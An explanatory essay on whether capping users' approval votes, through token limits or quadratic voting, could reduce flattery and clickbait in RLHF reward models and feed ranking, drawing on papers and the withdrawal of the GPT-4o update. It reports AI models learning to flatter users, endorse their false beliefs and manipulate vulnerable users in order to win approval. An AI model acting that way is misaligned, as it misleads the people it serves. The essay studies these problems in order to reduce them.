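# Limited feedback budgets as a defence against clickbait and flattery in reward learning

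## What a feedback budget is and what it is meant to fix

A feedback budget is a fixed allowance of votes or credits that one person may spend over a set of items or a period. Without a limit, a daily chatbot user might give a thumbs-up to thirty answers in a week. One found the error in her tax spreadsheet, another told her that her business plan was brilliant, and most were just fine, but the developer's log shows thirty identical marks. If she has only five thumbs-up a week, she can't mark all thirty answers, so she has a reason to consider which ones deserve it.

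The proposal is for developers who train AI systems on approval votes, and platforms that rank posts by them, to limit how many votes each person can give. Clickbait and flattery collect a lot of approval when votes are unlimited. If most of that approval is weak, people should drop it first when votes are scarce, and the remaining votes should be a better guide to what they value. The proposal therefore depends on preference intensity, meaning how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, not just which one they prefer. If people enjoy flattery strongly as well as often, they will use their limited votes on it too.

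The simplest budget allows one vote per item. Other designs let a person put several votes on one item and may require more credits for each extra vote. In quadratic voting, for example, putting v votes on an item uses v squared credits. No study appears to have trained an AI system on budgeted feedback, so the evidence for the idea is indirect, and much of it comes from surveys, voting experiments and platforms that ration votes.

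### From approval to reward

Preference data are records of which outputs people chose, liked or rated highly. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook on training language models with human feedback, describes the common ways of collecting them: a choice between two answers side by side, a score from 1 to 5 for a single answer, or a thumb up or down. In some interfaces, raters also record how much better one answer is. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave its early raters an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but used only which answer they preferred in training.

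A reward model learns from such records to predict how much people will approve of an output. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score r. To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

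In *Lecture 2* of his course, Lambert derives the sigmoid formula for the chance that one answer beats another. Each answer has a positive strength, and the chance that a beats b is a's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the answer's score, lets the scores take any value. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by a's strength then gives the sigmoid of a's score minus b's.

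Suppose the reward model scores answer a at 2.0 and answer b at 1.0. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 would choose a. Adding ten to both scores wouldn't change the prediction, which depends only on the difference. In training, each recorded choice carries a penalty of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, the penalty is about 0.31 when a rater chose a and 1.31 when a rater chose b. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. If the data contain many choices between these two answers and 73% of them favour a, the best-fitting gap is about 1. The gap therefore reflects how consistently raters chose a, but not how strongly they preferred it.

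Thumbs and hearts each rate a single response rather than compare two, so they need a slightly different reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one at Meta on a million chatbot responses, each labelled 1 if the user had left a heart-shaped "Love" reaction and 0 if not. The model scores a response by estimating the probability that it will receive a heart.

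The developer then trains the chatbot itself, which the field calls the policy, to produce outputs that score well. This whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop in plain terms: the developer gives the model a prompt, scores the responses it writes, and updates it so that higher-scoring responses become more likely. In the standard form the policy maximises

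average r − β × KL(policy, reference model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. It does not repair the scores. If people reward flattery, a tendency that training amplifies according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), then flattering answers carry a higher r and the policy moves towards them. A feedback budget would intervene before any of this, at the point where a person decides what to press.

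### Four things people call scarce feedback

A feedback budget makes a signal scarce by setting a rule that limits how often users can give it. A user with five thumbs-up a week faces an opportunity cost, because she can't give another answer the vote she has already used. A feedback budget creates only this kind of scarcity, and other kinds do not have the same effect.

Feedback is sparse when people seldom bother to give it, though nothing limits them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers could rate any response, but they rated only about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), or about one rating per person every four months. A cap of five ratings a week would have affected few of them, if any. Programmers at work may be unusually reluctant to stop and rate things,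 but such low use is a problem for the proposal, because a budget can separate strong approval from weak only where people would otherwise exceed it. A budget would constrain people more on a social feed, where they may like dozens of posts in a sitting.

Nam and her co-authors say users stay silent because they lack the motivation to interrupt their work. The design of feedback buttons may also discourage them. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), which drew on tests with eBay users, found that feedback features often didn't explain clearly what the user would gain. A promise that feedback will "help improve the model" mostly describes a benefit to the company.

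Giving feedback can also require money or effort. To leave a heart in Meta's chatbot, a user had to press and hold on the message, and only about 0.1% of messages received one. The extra second probably screens out some idle approval. But hearts were unlimited, so a user willing to take that second could give one to every message, including the flattering ones. Charging money would also discourage casual votes, but it would give more influence to people with more to spend.

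Last, a developer has a limited budget for buying labels. Lambert puts a small contract for human preference data at about $500,000, so research groups have studied which comparisons are worth paying for. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model improved more from 5,000 to 10,000 pairs of answers expected to differ widely in quality than from 60,000 pairs chosen at random. A large language model supplied the labels in place of human raters. The gain may depend on the selection rule. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a different rule on models of up to 7 billion parameters and found almost no improvement over random choice. This research is about which questions a developer should ask, and it gives the people answering no more reason than before to weigh one approval against another.

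### Noise and bias

Collecting more judgements averages out noise, which is random error, but not bias, which is error in one direction. Suppose that careful judgement would give a plain answer 6.5 points out of 10 and a flattering one 6.0, and that individual ratings scatter around those values with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of four ratings is then typically off by about 1 point, enough to put the answers in the wrong order by chance. The average of 10,000 is typically off by about 0.02. But if every rater adds one point to the flattering answer because it is pleasant to read, its average settles at 7.0, ahead of the plain answer, and further ratings only make the developer more confident in the wrong order.

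Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the distinction to raters who work under strain. The effects of mood average out as labels accumulate if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but averaging does not remove the effect of strain if it keeps pushing judgements the same way, even when no rater influences another. They offer this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it.

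A feedback budget cuts the number of ratings, which adds noise, in the hope of reducing bias. In the example, suppose the budget left only 1,000 ratings of each answer but reduced the bias from 1 point to 0.3. The flattering answer would average 6.3, give or take 0.06, and the two answers would be ranked correctly. If the bias fell only to 0.6, the flattering answer would still rank first, and the developer would have lost nine tenths of the ratings without correcting the ranking.

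Choices between two answers behave a little differently from scores. If 60 people in 100 prefer the plain answer but one in ten presses the wrong button by mistake, about 58 in 100 recorded choices will favour it, however many people take part. Slips like these shrink the gap between the two answers' scores without reversing it, and reward models can still perform well with many of them. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with a quarter of its labels randomised still scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models where guessing would score about 50%. With half the labels randomised, it scored 75.7%.

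*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated random and systematic errors in the ratings used to train a model that predicts human scores. With random errors in 30% of the ratings, the model still explained more than half the variation in scores. Systematic errors did more damage, with the figure falling below 40% once they affected half the ratings, but the comparison is loose because the shares differ. The result also may not apply to rankings, because a rater who marks everything two points too high spoils a prediction of absolute scores but doesn't change the order of the answers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* found that a systematic shift in the labels did almost no harm. The bias that matters for flattery favours a particular kind of answer, as in the example above, and so changes the order.

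### Considered preference

Calling an error a bias assumes a correct value that it departs from. For a feedback budget, that value is a person's considered preference, meaning what they would endorse on reflection rather than what pleases them in the moment. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi similarly distinguished actual preferences, which show in what people choose and say, from informed preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts. He used drug addiction as one example.

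*Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies the test later, using "reflective endorsement", the degree to which a person looking back, with whatever preferences they hold by then, still supports the way things went. The two standards can give different results. For example, a user whose tastes have shifted after months of praise from a chatbot may look back and approve of all of it, though she would have objected at the start had she known what was coming.

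Developers have seen users' momentary approval diverge from their considered approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model markedly more flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

A budget could narrow that gap by filtering out faint approval or by making people stop and think before they vote. The second effect would matter more if *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is right that people in new situations often form their preferences by reflecting, rather than already having them. But limiting votes gives people no new facts, so a user who has not noticed that the tax advice she received was wrong would still be willing to use one of her five votes to approve it.

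### Budgets for raters and budgets for users

Raters are paid to judge outputs, while users react to them while using a product. Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, according to Lambert, though products also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and choices from users. A feedback budget would work differently for each group.

A developer can show a rater a whole batch at once, say ten pairs of answers with twenty credits to divide among them, and the rater can read everything before allocating any. A user has to spread her allowance over time without knowing what later answers will be like, so she may run out early or save votes that she never uses. She also chooses which answers to judge, while a rater has to judge whatever is assigned.

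Users and raters also differ in their exposure to flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) warn in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training a model to maximise human feedback gives it an incentive to manipulate users who are vulnerable to manipulation. A rater who reads a stranger's conversation is at least not the target of the compliments. Lambert mentions that the researcher John Schulman has raised a related question, whether the person who judges the answers should be someone other than the person who wrote the prompt. But some raters both write the prompts and judge the answers, which exposes them to the same flattery as users.

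That would seem to favour rationing users, whose approval is more exposed. Rationing raters is easier to try, because a developer can set the task, explain the rules and pay for the extra time it takes to weigh trade-offs. But success with raters might not carry over to users. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators who work from guidelines often have different priorities from everyday users, and Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists as an open question whether labels made in a workplace transfer to end users at all.

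## How free feedback comes to reward clickbait and flattery

### Clickbait and impulse

A platform that ranks posts by clicks, likes and viewing time assumes that people's behaviour shows what they value. Economists call this assumption revealed preference, and it fails when people act on impulse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host may conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, even though she was hoping someone would take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could have safely refilled it.

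Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and they treat its preferences as the user's real ones. The user sees items one at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1 and she automatically moves on to the next. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she stays. Each item is worth v to her on average while she still wants what the platform offers. After each item, she still wants it with probability q. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. Viewing any item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing.

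A session therefore has two parts. While she wants to be there, she sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, impulse alone keeps her scrolling for an average of p/(1 − p) more items, and she loses W on each. Adding the parts together gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, system 2 foresees it and she doesn't open the app at all.

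With v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.8 and nothing to tempt system 1 (p = 0), the user sees 5 items and gains 2.5. Suppose the platform then changes what it shows and her sessions grow to 6 items. If the new posts hold her real interest for longer, raising q to about 0.83, her gain rises to 3.0. If they are only harder to stop scrolling through, with p at 0.5, her gain falls to 1.5. The platform logs 6 items in both cases. If it keeps raising p, her sessions lengthen to 7.5 items at p = 0.71, where her gain reaches zero. If p rises any further, she abruptly quits the platform, even though she had been one of its most engaged users.

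The platform in this model tries to please the user and has no profit motive, but it misreads her behaviour. Impulsive appeal is not always harmful, because posts that are harder to resist may also be more worthwhile. If they are, session length and value rise together for a while before they diverge.

Kleinberg and colleagues offer a theory without data, and their model uses session length as the signal. Their argument applies to likes, and so to a vote budget, only if people also press the like button on impulse.

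### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted to see. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

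Milli and colleagues found that users rated tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets from a chronological feed. Users rated the political tweets the ranking chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, and judged them 0.75 standard deviations angrier. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking.

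The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets she had rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side. The feed contained less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards her opponents. Some of what looks like an impulsive taste for conflict may therefore be a considered preference, which a vote budget would leave in place. Milli and colleagues could avoid much of this side effect by breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility to opponents.

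Twenty tweets is a small pool to choose from, and half of them came from the engagement ranking. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. A bigger problem with citing the audit in support of a feedback budget is that the survey answers were free too, since a user could say yes to all twenty tweets. The difference between her engagement and her answers came from asking her a deliberate question, not from scarcity, so a platform could respond by running more surveys. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already include predicted survey answers in their rankings, and that this can make users more likely to return.

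### How training amplifies flattery

On a social feed, the reward determines which existing posts people see, whereas in a chatbot it changes what the model writes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, works out when that change makes flattery more common. They call a response sycophantic only if it endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

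The RLHF objective, which rewards high scores and charges a price β for moving away from the starting model, has an exact solution. The ideal trained policy takes each response's probability under the starting model, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It follows that, for any trait a response may or may not have,

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(trait, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

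where the covariance and the average both run over the starting model's own responses. The covariance is positive when responses with the trait tend to carry larger weights, which means higher rewards. Training therefore makes a trait more common whenever it goes along with high reward among the responses the model already produces, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

Suppose a user has made a mistake, and the starting model endorses it 40% of the time and corrects it 60% of the time. The reward model scores endorsements at 1.0 and corrections at 0.5. With β = 1, the trained model endorses the mistake 52% of the time. With β = 0.25, which lets the policy move much further from the starting model, the rate is 83%. If the scores were swapped, β = 1 would lower the rate to 29%. If the starting model always corrected the user, training would change nothing, because there would be no endorsements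 to reward.

With light optimisation, only average scores matter, so flattery grows if endorsements score higher on average than corrections. With heavy optimisation, a few endorsements with extremely high scores can outweigh the average.

The next step is to trace the scores back to the raters. Only some comparisons can tilt the reward towards agreement, namely those that set an agreeing response against a correcting one. The paper calls them mixed pairs and summarises them in one number:

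mixed-pair bias = average of log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing response in a given pair. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, endorsements get the higher average score exactly when this number is above zero. If the fit is imperfect, the bias has to exceed a margin that depends on the size of the errors.

Because the statistic averages log-odds, a few cases in which raters firmly reject flattery can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it. If 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine of ten mixed pairs, but only 5% do in the tenth, where the mistake is dangerous, the log-odds are 0.20 for each of the nine and −2.94 for the tenth. The average is −0.11, so the reward favours correction. To make a chatbot less sycophantic, a feedback budget has to change the outcome of mixed pairs, and dropping idle votes on other pairs won't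 help.

Shapira and his co-authors tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and either added a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge a correct answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the endorsements did on roughly 30 to 40%.

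They also tested whether this tilt predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N means stronger optimisation. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward leaned towards agreement and fell on the others. They had measured the tilt on a different model's responses, so the prediction held beyond that data. However, the experiments began with finished reward models and did not measure the raters' choices behind them. The link from biased raters to biased rewards therefore rests on the mathematics and on earlier evidence that people tend to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs.

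Raters might prefer an answer that agrees with the prompt writer's belief because it seems kinder, or because they share the belief and so think the answer is correct. Shared mistakes should matter most when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because someone with a misconception is then also grading the correction. The paper conjectures, but does not test, that labels collected this way produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters. If so, this counts against thumbs-up data, since nearly every thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

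The paper also derives a fix that doesn't change the votes. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep flattery from rising above its starting level. The developer needs a reliable way to detect these endorsements, which is hard when users only hint at their beliefs.

### Training on users' reactions

According to OpenAI, its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it later withdrew, added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately, but the company's early view was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which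 had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Free feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they use the product. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some expert testers found the model slightly "off", but the company went ahead because users had rated it well. A test based on users' approval was unlikely to catch a model that had learned to win their approval. Because several changes were released together, it is unclear how much of the flattery the thumbs ratings caused. OpenAI also considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A budget that limited thumbs-down ratings as strictly as thumbs-up ratings could lose that information.

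*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared responses, but the team also trained models to predict user reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or another message within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions for thumbs-up and for continuing the chat correlated highly with the annotators' reward model. The team still concluded that the user signals were unfit for direct optimisation.

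One reason was that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, among pleasantries such as "thank you" and "have a good night". A model trained on those votes learns to reward pleasantries. Users also tended not to rate the early turns, in which the chatbot asked what they wanted, and rated only the final concrete answer. The resulting reward favoured long answers over clarifying questions, even though the questions may have made the good answer possible.

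Context caused further errors. The ratio of positive to negative votes differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict votes from the type of conversation rather than the quality of the response. It could also use signs of how satisfied the user had been in earlier turns. Nie and colleagues give no figures for any of these biases, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Their product also aims for engagement. This makes their objection to thumbs-up data more striking, but it is little help in judging whether their annotators' preferences were the considered ones.

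The team still used predicted thumbs-up and continuation as extra scores when choosing responses for fine-tuning data, which optimises these signals less strongly. The failure of version 12 had made them cautious. By the reward model's scores, version 12 beat the previous version 70.7% of the time on user conversations, above the usual 50 to 65%. But it won only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations, and the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Annotators supplied the main reward for that version too, so its failure is a warning about optimising any learned reward too hard and does not isolate the effect of user votes.

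### Does flattery start with preference data?

Three papers from October and November 2026 question how much preference data is to blame for flattery. Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it on example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training comes later, through RLHF or through methods such as direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. If a model flatters users before preference training begins, the votes people cast during that training can't be the original cause.

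Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, how often it agreed with a user's opinions, and how far it protected a user's self-image when giving advice. In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one family, Tülu 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, but the rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 50.9% to 45.1%.

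These results don't rule out human preferences as one cause of flattery. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, which may have introduced a tendency to flatter. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. They did not examine training on live votes like those in the GPT-4o update.

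Part of the dispute comes from treating different behaviours as one. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. In some tests, the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B". In others, the user responded to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every base model moved towards the claim in the prompt, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. Base models mostly kept their answers when the user objected, but models gave way more often after further training. This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu 3 it peaked at that stage and preference training reduced it, whereas in OLMo 2 it kept growing through the later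 stages.

Yao and colleagues found that training after the base stage widens the margin by which models favour their own answers. A false claim in the prompt then changes a model's answer less often, even if it shifts the model's probabilities just as much. Counting only changed answers would therefore make it look as though the model had become harder to influence.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how much each answer in several preference datasets agreed with the user, then checked whether people preferred the more agreeable answer. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where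 users vote between chatbots, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected judgements from annotators in five countries.

Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims, which is not a fault. But the averages hide large differences. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. None of the datasets rationed anyone's choices, so something else must explain the contrast, such as who judged, what they saw and how the task was presented to them. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the preference for agreement without a budget. The contrast doesn't test the conjecture about people who label answers to their own prompts, because too much else differs between the datasets. The researchers also didn't train a model on these labels to measure the resulting flattery.

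They did find sources of flattery that involve no human votes. When they trained a small model with an AI judge, instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness produced inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for instructions that emphasised the opposite values. They had chosen those values because they seemed likely to encourage flattery, so the difference shows that a judge's instructions can have this effect, but not how often they do. In 14 finished models, placing a matching user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average.

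Later training can reduce a flaw that began in an earlier stage, as shown by the fall in Tülu 3's rate of abandoning correct answers. Better preference data could therefore reduce flattery even if preference data did not cause it. But it would probably remove only part of the flattery, because RLHF penalizes the policy for moving away from the model it started from, which already had flattering habits.

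### Which causes a budget could reach

Some causes of clickbait and flattery don't involve votes. A limit on likes would not restrain a platform that ranks posts by viewing time, because viewing a post doesn't use up a like. It would not change fine-tuning data, an AI judge's instructions or a profile placed in the prompt either. Habits can also come from the conversation itself. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from their reward model during training, but the chatbot's average use of them still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per response. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier turns.

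A budget also can't prevent people from sincerely approving of a wrong answer, as in the earlier tax example. Even well-judged votes can mislead a reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if people mostly approve of agreement when they are right, the model may learn that agreement is good in general. A budget might also worsen the neglect of clarifying questions, because a user who is saving her votes has even less reason to use one before she gets her answer.

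A budget could reduce effortless, indiscriminate approval, such as a thumbs-up that means "thank you", a like given while scrolling, or a vote for the kinder of two answers by someone with little preference between them. Removing these votes helps only if flattering answers lose a larger share of their approval than honest ones do. Suppose flattering answers receive 60 thumbs-up and corrections receive 40. If a budget halves both, flattering answers still get 60% of the votes. If flattering answers fall to 20 and corrections only to 30, the flattering share drops to 40%, and the reward can begin to favour corrections.

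## How a limited budget changes what people report

When people have a limited number of votes, any vote they use on one answer is unavailable for another. Whether flattering answers then lose more of their approval than honest ones depends on what else people could vote for and on the rules for using their votes.

### Three ways to ration votes

Suppose a user has seen n answers and attaches a felt value u to each, with zero for those that leave her cold. She is sincere, meaning that she wants her votes to favour the answers she values, and she assumes that each extra vote helps an answer by the same amount. She then chooses her votes v₁, v₂ and so on to make

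u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

as large as the budget allows.

If a rater has k tokens and can put only one on each answer, she gives them to the k answers with the highest felt values. Otherwise, she could raise the total felt value of the answers she marks by moving a token to a better one. Her tokens show which answers are in her top k, but not how much more she values them than the rest.

With linear credits, each vote uses one credit, and a rater can put as many votes as she likes on one answer. She puts them all on her favourite, even if it is worth 5.0 to her and the runner-up 4.9, because moving a vote there from any other answer raises the total.

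Under quadratic voting, v votes on one answer cost v² credits from a budget of B. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second another 3 and the third another 5. If she can cast fractions of a vote, a small addition to v votes costs about 2v credits per vote, so each credit brings her a value of about u/(2v). If that ratio were higher for one answer than for another, she would gain by moving credits to it. At her best allocation the ratio is therefore the same for every answer she votes on, which makes her votes proportional to her felt values. Scaling them to use up the budget gives

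vᵢ = uᵢ × √B / √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)

where the denominator is the length of the list of felt values, treated as a vector. Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, derive the same formula for a budget of 1, using a model that the economist Glen Weyl suggested to them.

Votes can also be negative. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a fixed-budget version in which a person who casts 4 votes for one option, 3 against another and 1 for a third spends 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 credits. If feedback worked this way, a thumbs-down would draw on the same allowance as a thumbs-up, and a user who dislikes flattery could spend credits to oppose it.

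### When a budget reduces flattery and when it increases it

Suppose a user sees ten answers. Five are mildly flattering and worth 2 each to her, two are useful and worth 5 each, and three are dull and worth nothing. If she has unlimited likes, she likes all seven answers that have any value to her, and the flattering ones get 5 of the 7 likes, or 71%.

If she has 100 quadratic credits instead, the square root of the sum of her squared values is √(5 × 2² + 2 × 5²) = √70, or about 8.37. Each point of felt value therefore gets 10/8.37, or about 1.2 votes, so a flattering answer gets 2.4 votes and a useful one gets 6.0. The five flattering answers use about 29 credits and the two useful ones about 71. Each group gets 12 votes in total, so flattery's share is 50%. If she can cast only whole votes, her best choice is nearly the same, with 12 votes for the useful answers and 11 for the flattering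 ones. With two tokens, she picks the two useful answers, and flattery's share is zero.

Suppose her enjoyment of each flattering answer is 6 rather than 2, and nothing else changes. Flattery still gets 71% with free likes, but it gets 75% with quadratic credits and 100% with two tokens.

| Rule | Flattery's share if worth 2 | Flattery's share if worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited likes | 71% | 71% |
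| Two tokens | 0% | 100% |
| Five tokens | 60% | 100% |
| Linear credits | 0% | 100% |
| 100 quadratic credits | 50% | 75% |

Quadratic credits reduce flattery's share of a user's votes exactly when the flattering answers she likes are worth less to her, on average, than the useful answers she likes. The number of flattering answers doesn't affect this condition. A budget therefore helps when she often likes flattering answers but only mildly, and does harm when she likes them more strongly than the useful ones.

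Tokens are riskier than quadratic votes because a small change in felt value can change where all of them go. If flattery's felt value rises from 4.9 to 5.1, its share of two tokens jumps from 0% to 100%, while its share of quadratic votes rises only from 71.0% to 71.8%. With seven or more tokens, the user in the example can mark everything she likes, so the budget has no effect.

A reward model scores answers one at a time, so it could learn more than each group's share of the total votes suggests. When likes are free, a flattering answer and a useful one get one like each. Under quadratic credits, a useful answer gets two and a half times as many votes as a flattering one, even though the two groups have equal totals.

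However, a budget reveals only relative values. The user would have cast the same votes if she had valued every answer twice as much. And if she had seen no useful answers that week, she would have spent all 100 credits on the five flattering ones, giving each about 4.5 votes instead of 2.4, even though she valued them no more. A developer who compares votes between users, or between one user's good and bad weeks, has to account for the other answers each person could have voted for.

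### Why the price is quadratic

The square in the cost rule comes from a theory of group decisions. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, consider a society choosing between two options, in which each person buys votes for the side she prefers. They ask what happens if v votes cost v to the power a, for any a above 1. If everyone agrees on the chance that one more vote will change the result, each person buys votes in proportion to

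u^(1/(a − 1))

With a = 2 the exponent is 1, so votes are proportional to values and the side with the greater total value wins. Lalley and Weyl prove that only a quadratic price guarantees this for every set of values. As a falls towards 1, small differences in intensity produce very large differences in votes, and the voter with the strongest preference decides the outcome. As a grows, everyone ends up buying a single vote, as in an ordinary majority vote.

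By the same formula, when flattery is worth 2, deducting v^1.5 from the budget would cut its share to 29%, while deducting v^3 would leave it at 61%. When flattery is worth 6, the shares are 78% and 73%. A lower exponent therefore reduces the share of anything people mildly approve of, but gives flattery a larger share if it is what they enjoy most. The theorem shows that the quadratic rule leads people to report felt values without exaggerating or flattening them, which is useful to a developer only if felt values are worth reporting. It doesn't show that the quadratic rule removes the most flattery.

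In the original version of the mechanism, people pay for votes with money. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, were the first to analyse it rigorously, for voters whose values are private, independent and within fixed limits. Their later paper reports that under these conditions almost all voters in a large population behave roughly as the simple model predicts, and that the loss of welfare generally shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of voters.

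Credits are harder to analyse than money because they are worth only what they can buy in other votes. Lalley and Weyl handle this by assuming that each voter has a large stock of credits and faces many small decisions, so a saved credit keeps a steady value. Casella and Sanchez wrote in 2019 that nobody had worked out the equilibrium theory for several decisions sharing one budget. People also may not follow the formula. When Casella and Sanchez tried a simplified version on four ballot propositions, 40% of participants put everything on one proposition, compared with the 24% the formula predicted.

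### Saving votes for later

Quadratic voting makes people trade one item against another, while storable votes make them trade influence over current decisions against influence over later ones. *Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) proposes the scheme for committees such as the governing council of the European Central Bank. Each member receives one vote per meeting and can cast it or save it, so a member who abstains at the first meeting can cast up to two votes at the second.

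A member's best strategy is to set thresholds. She casts no votes if her preference is weaker than the first threshold, one if it is between the first and second, and so on. In the simplest case, there are two members and two meetings, and the strength of each preference is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If a member gives both meetings equal weight, she should vote at the first only if her preference is at least 0.5, the average strength, because if it is weaker she expects to have a stronger preference at the second.

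Casella shows that in this case a member who uses any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 does better on average than under ordinary voting, whatever threshold the other member uses. This is encouraging for a feedback budget, since few users would calculate an exact threshold. But with three or five members and two meetings, storable votes do slightly worse than ordinary votes, because a member with saved votes can sometimes outvote a majority that cares at least as much.

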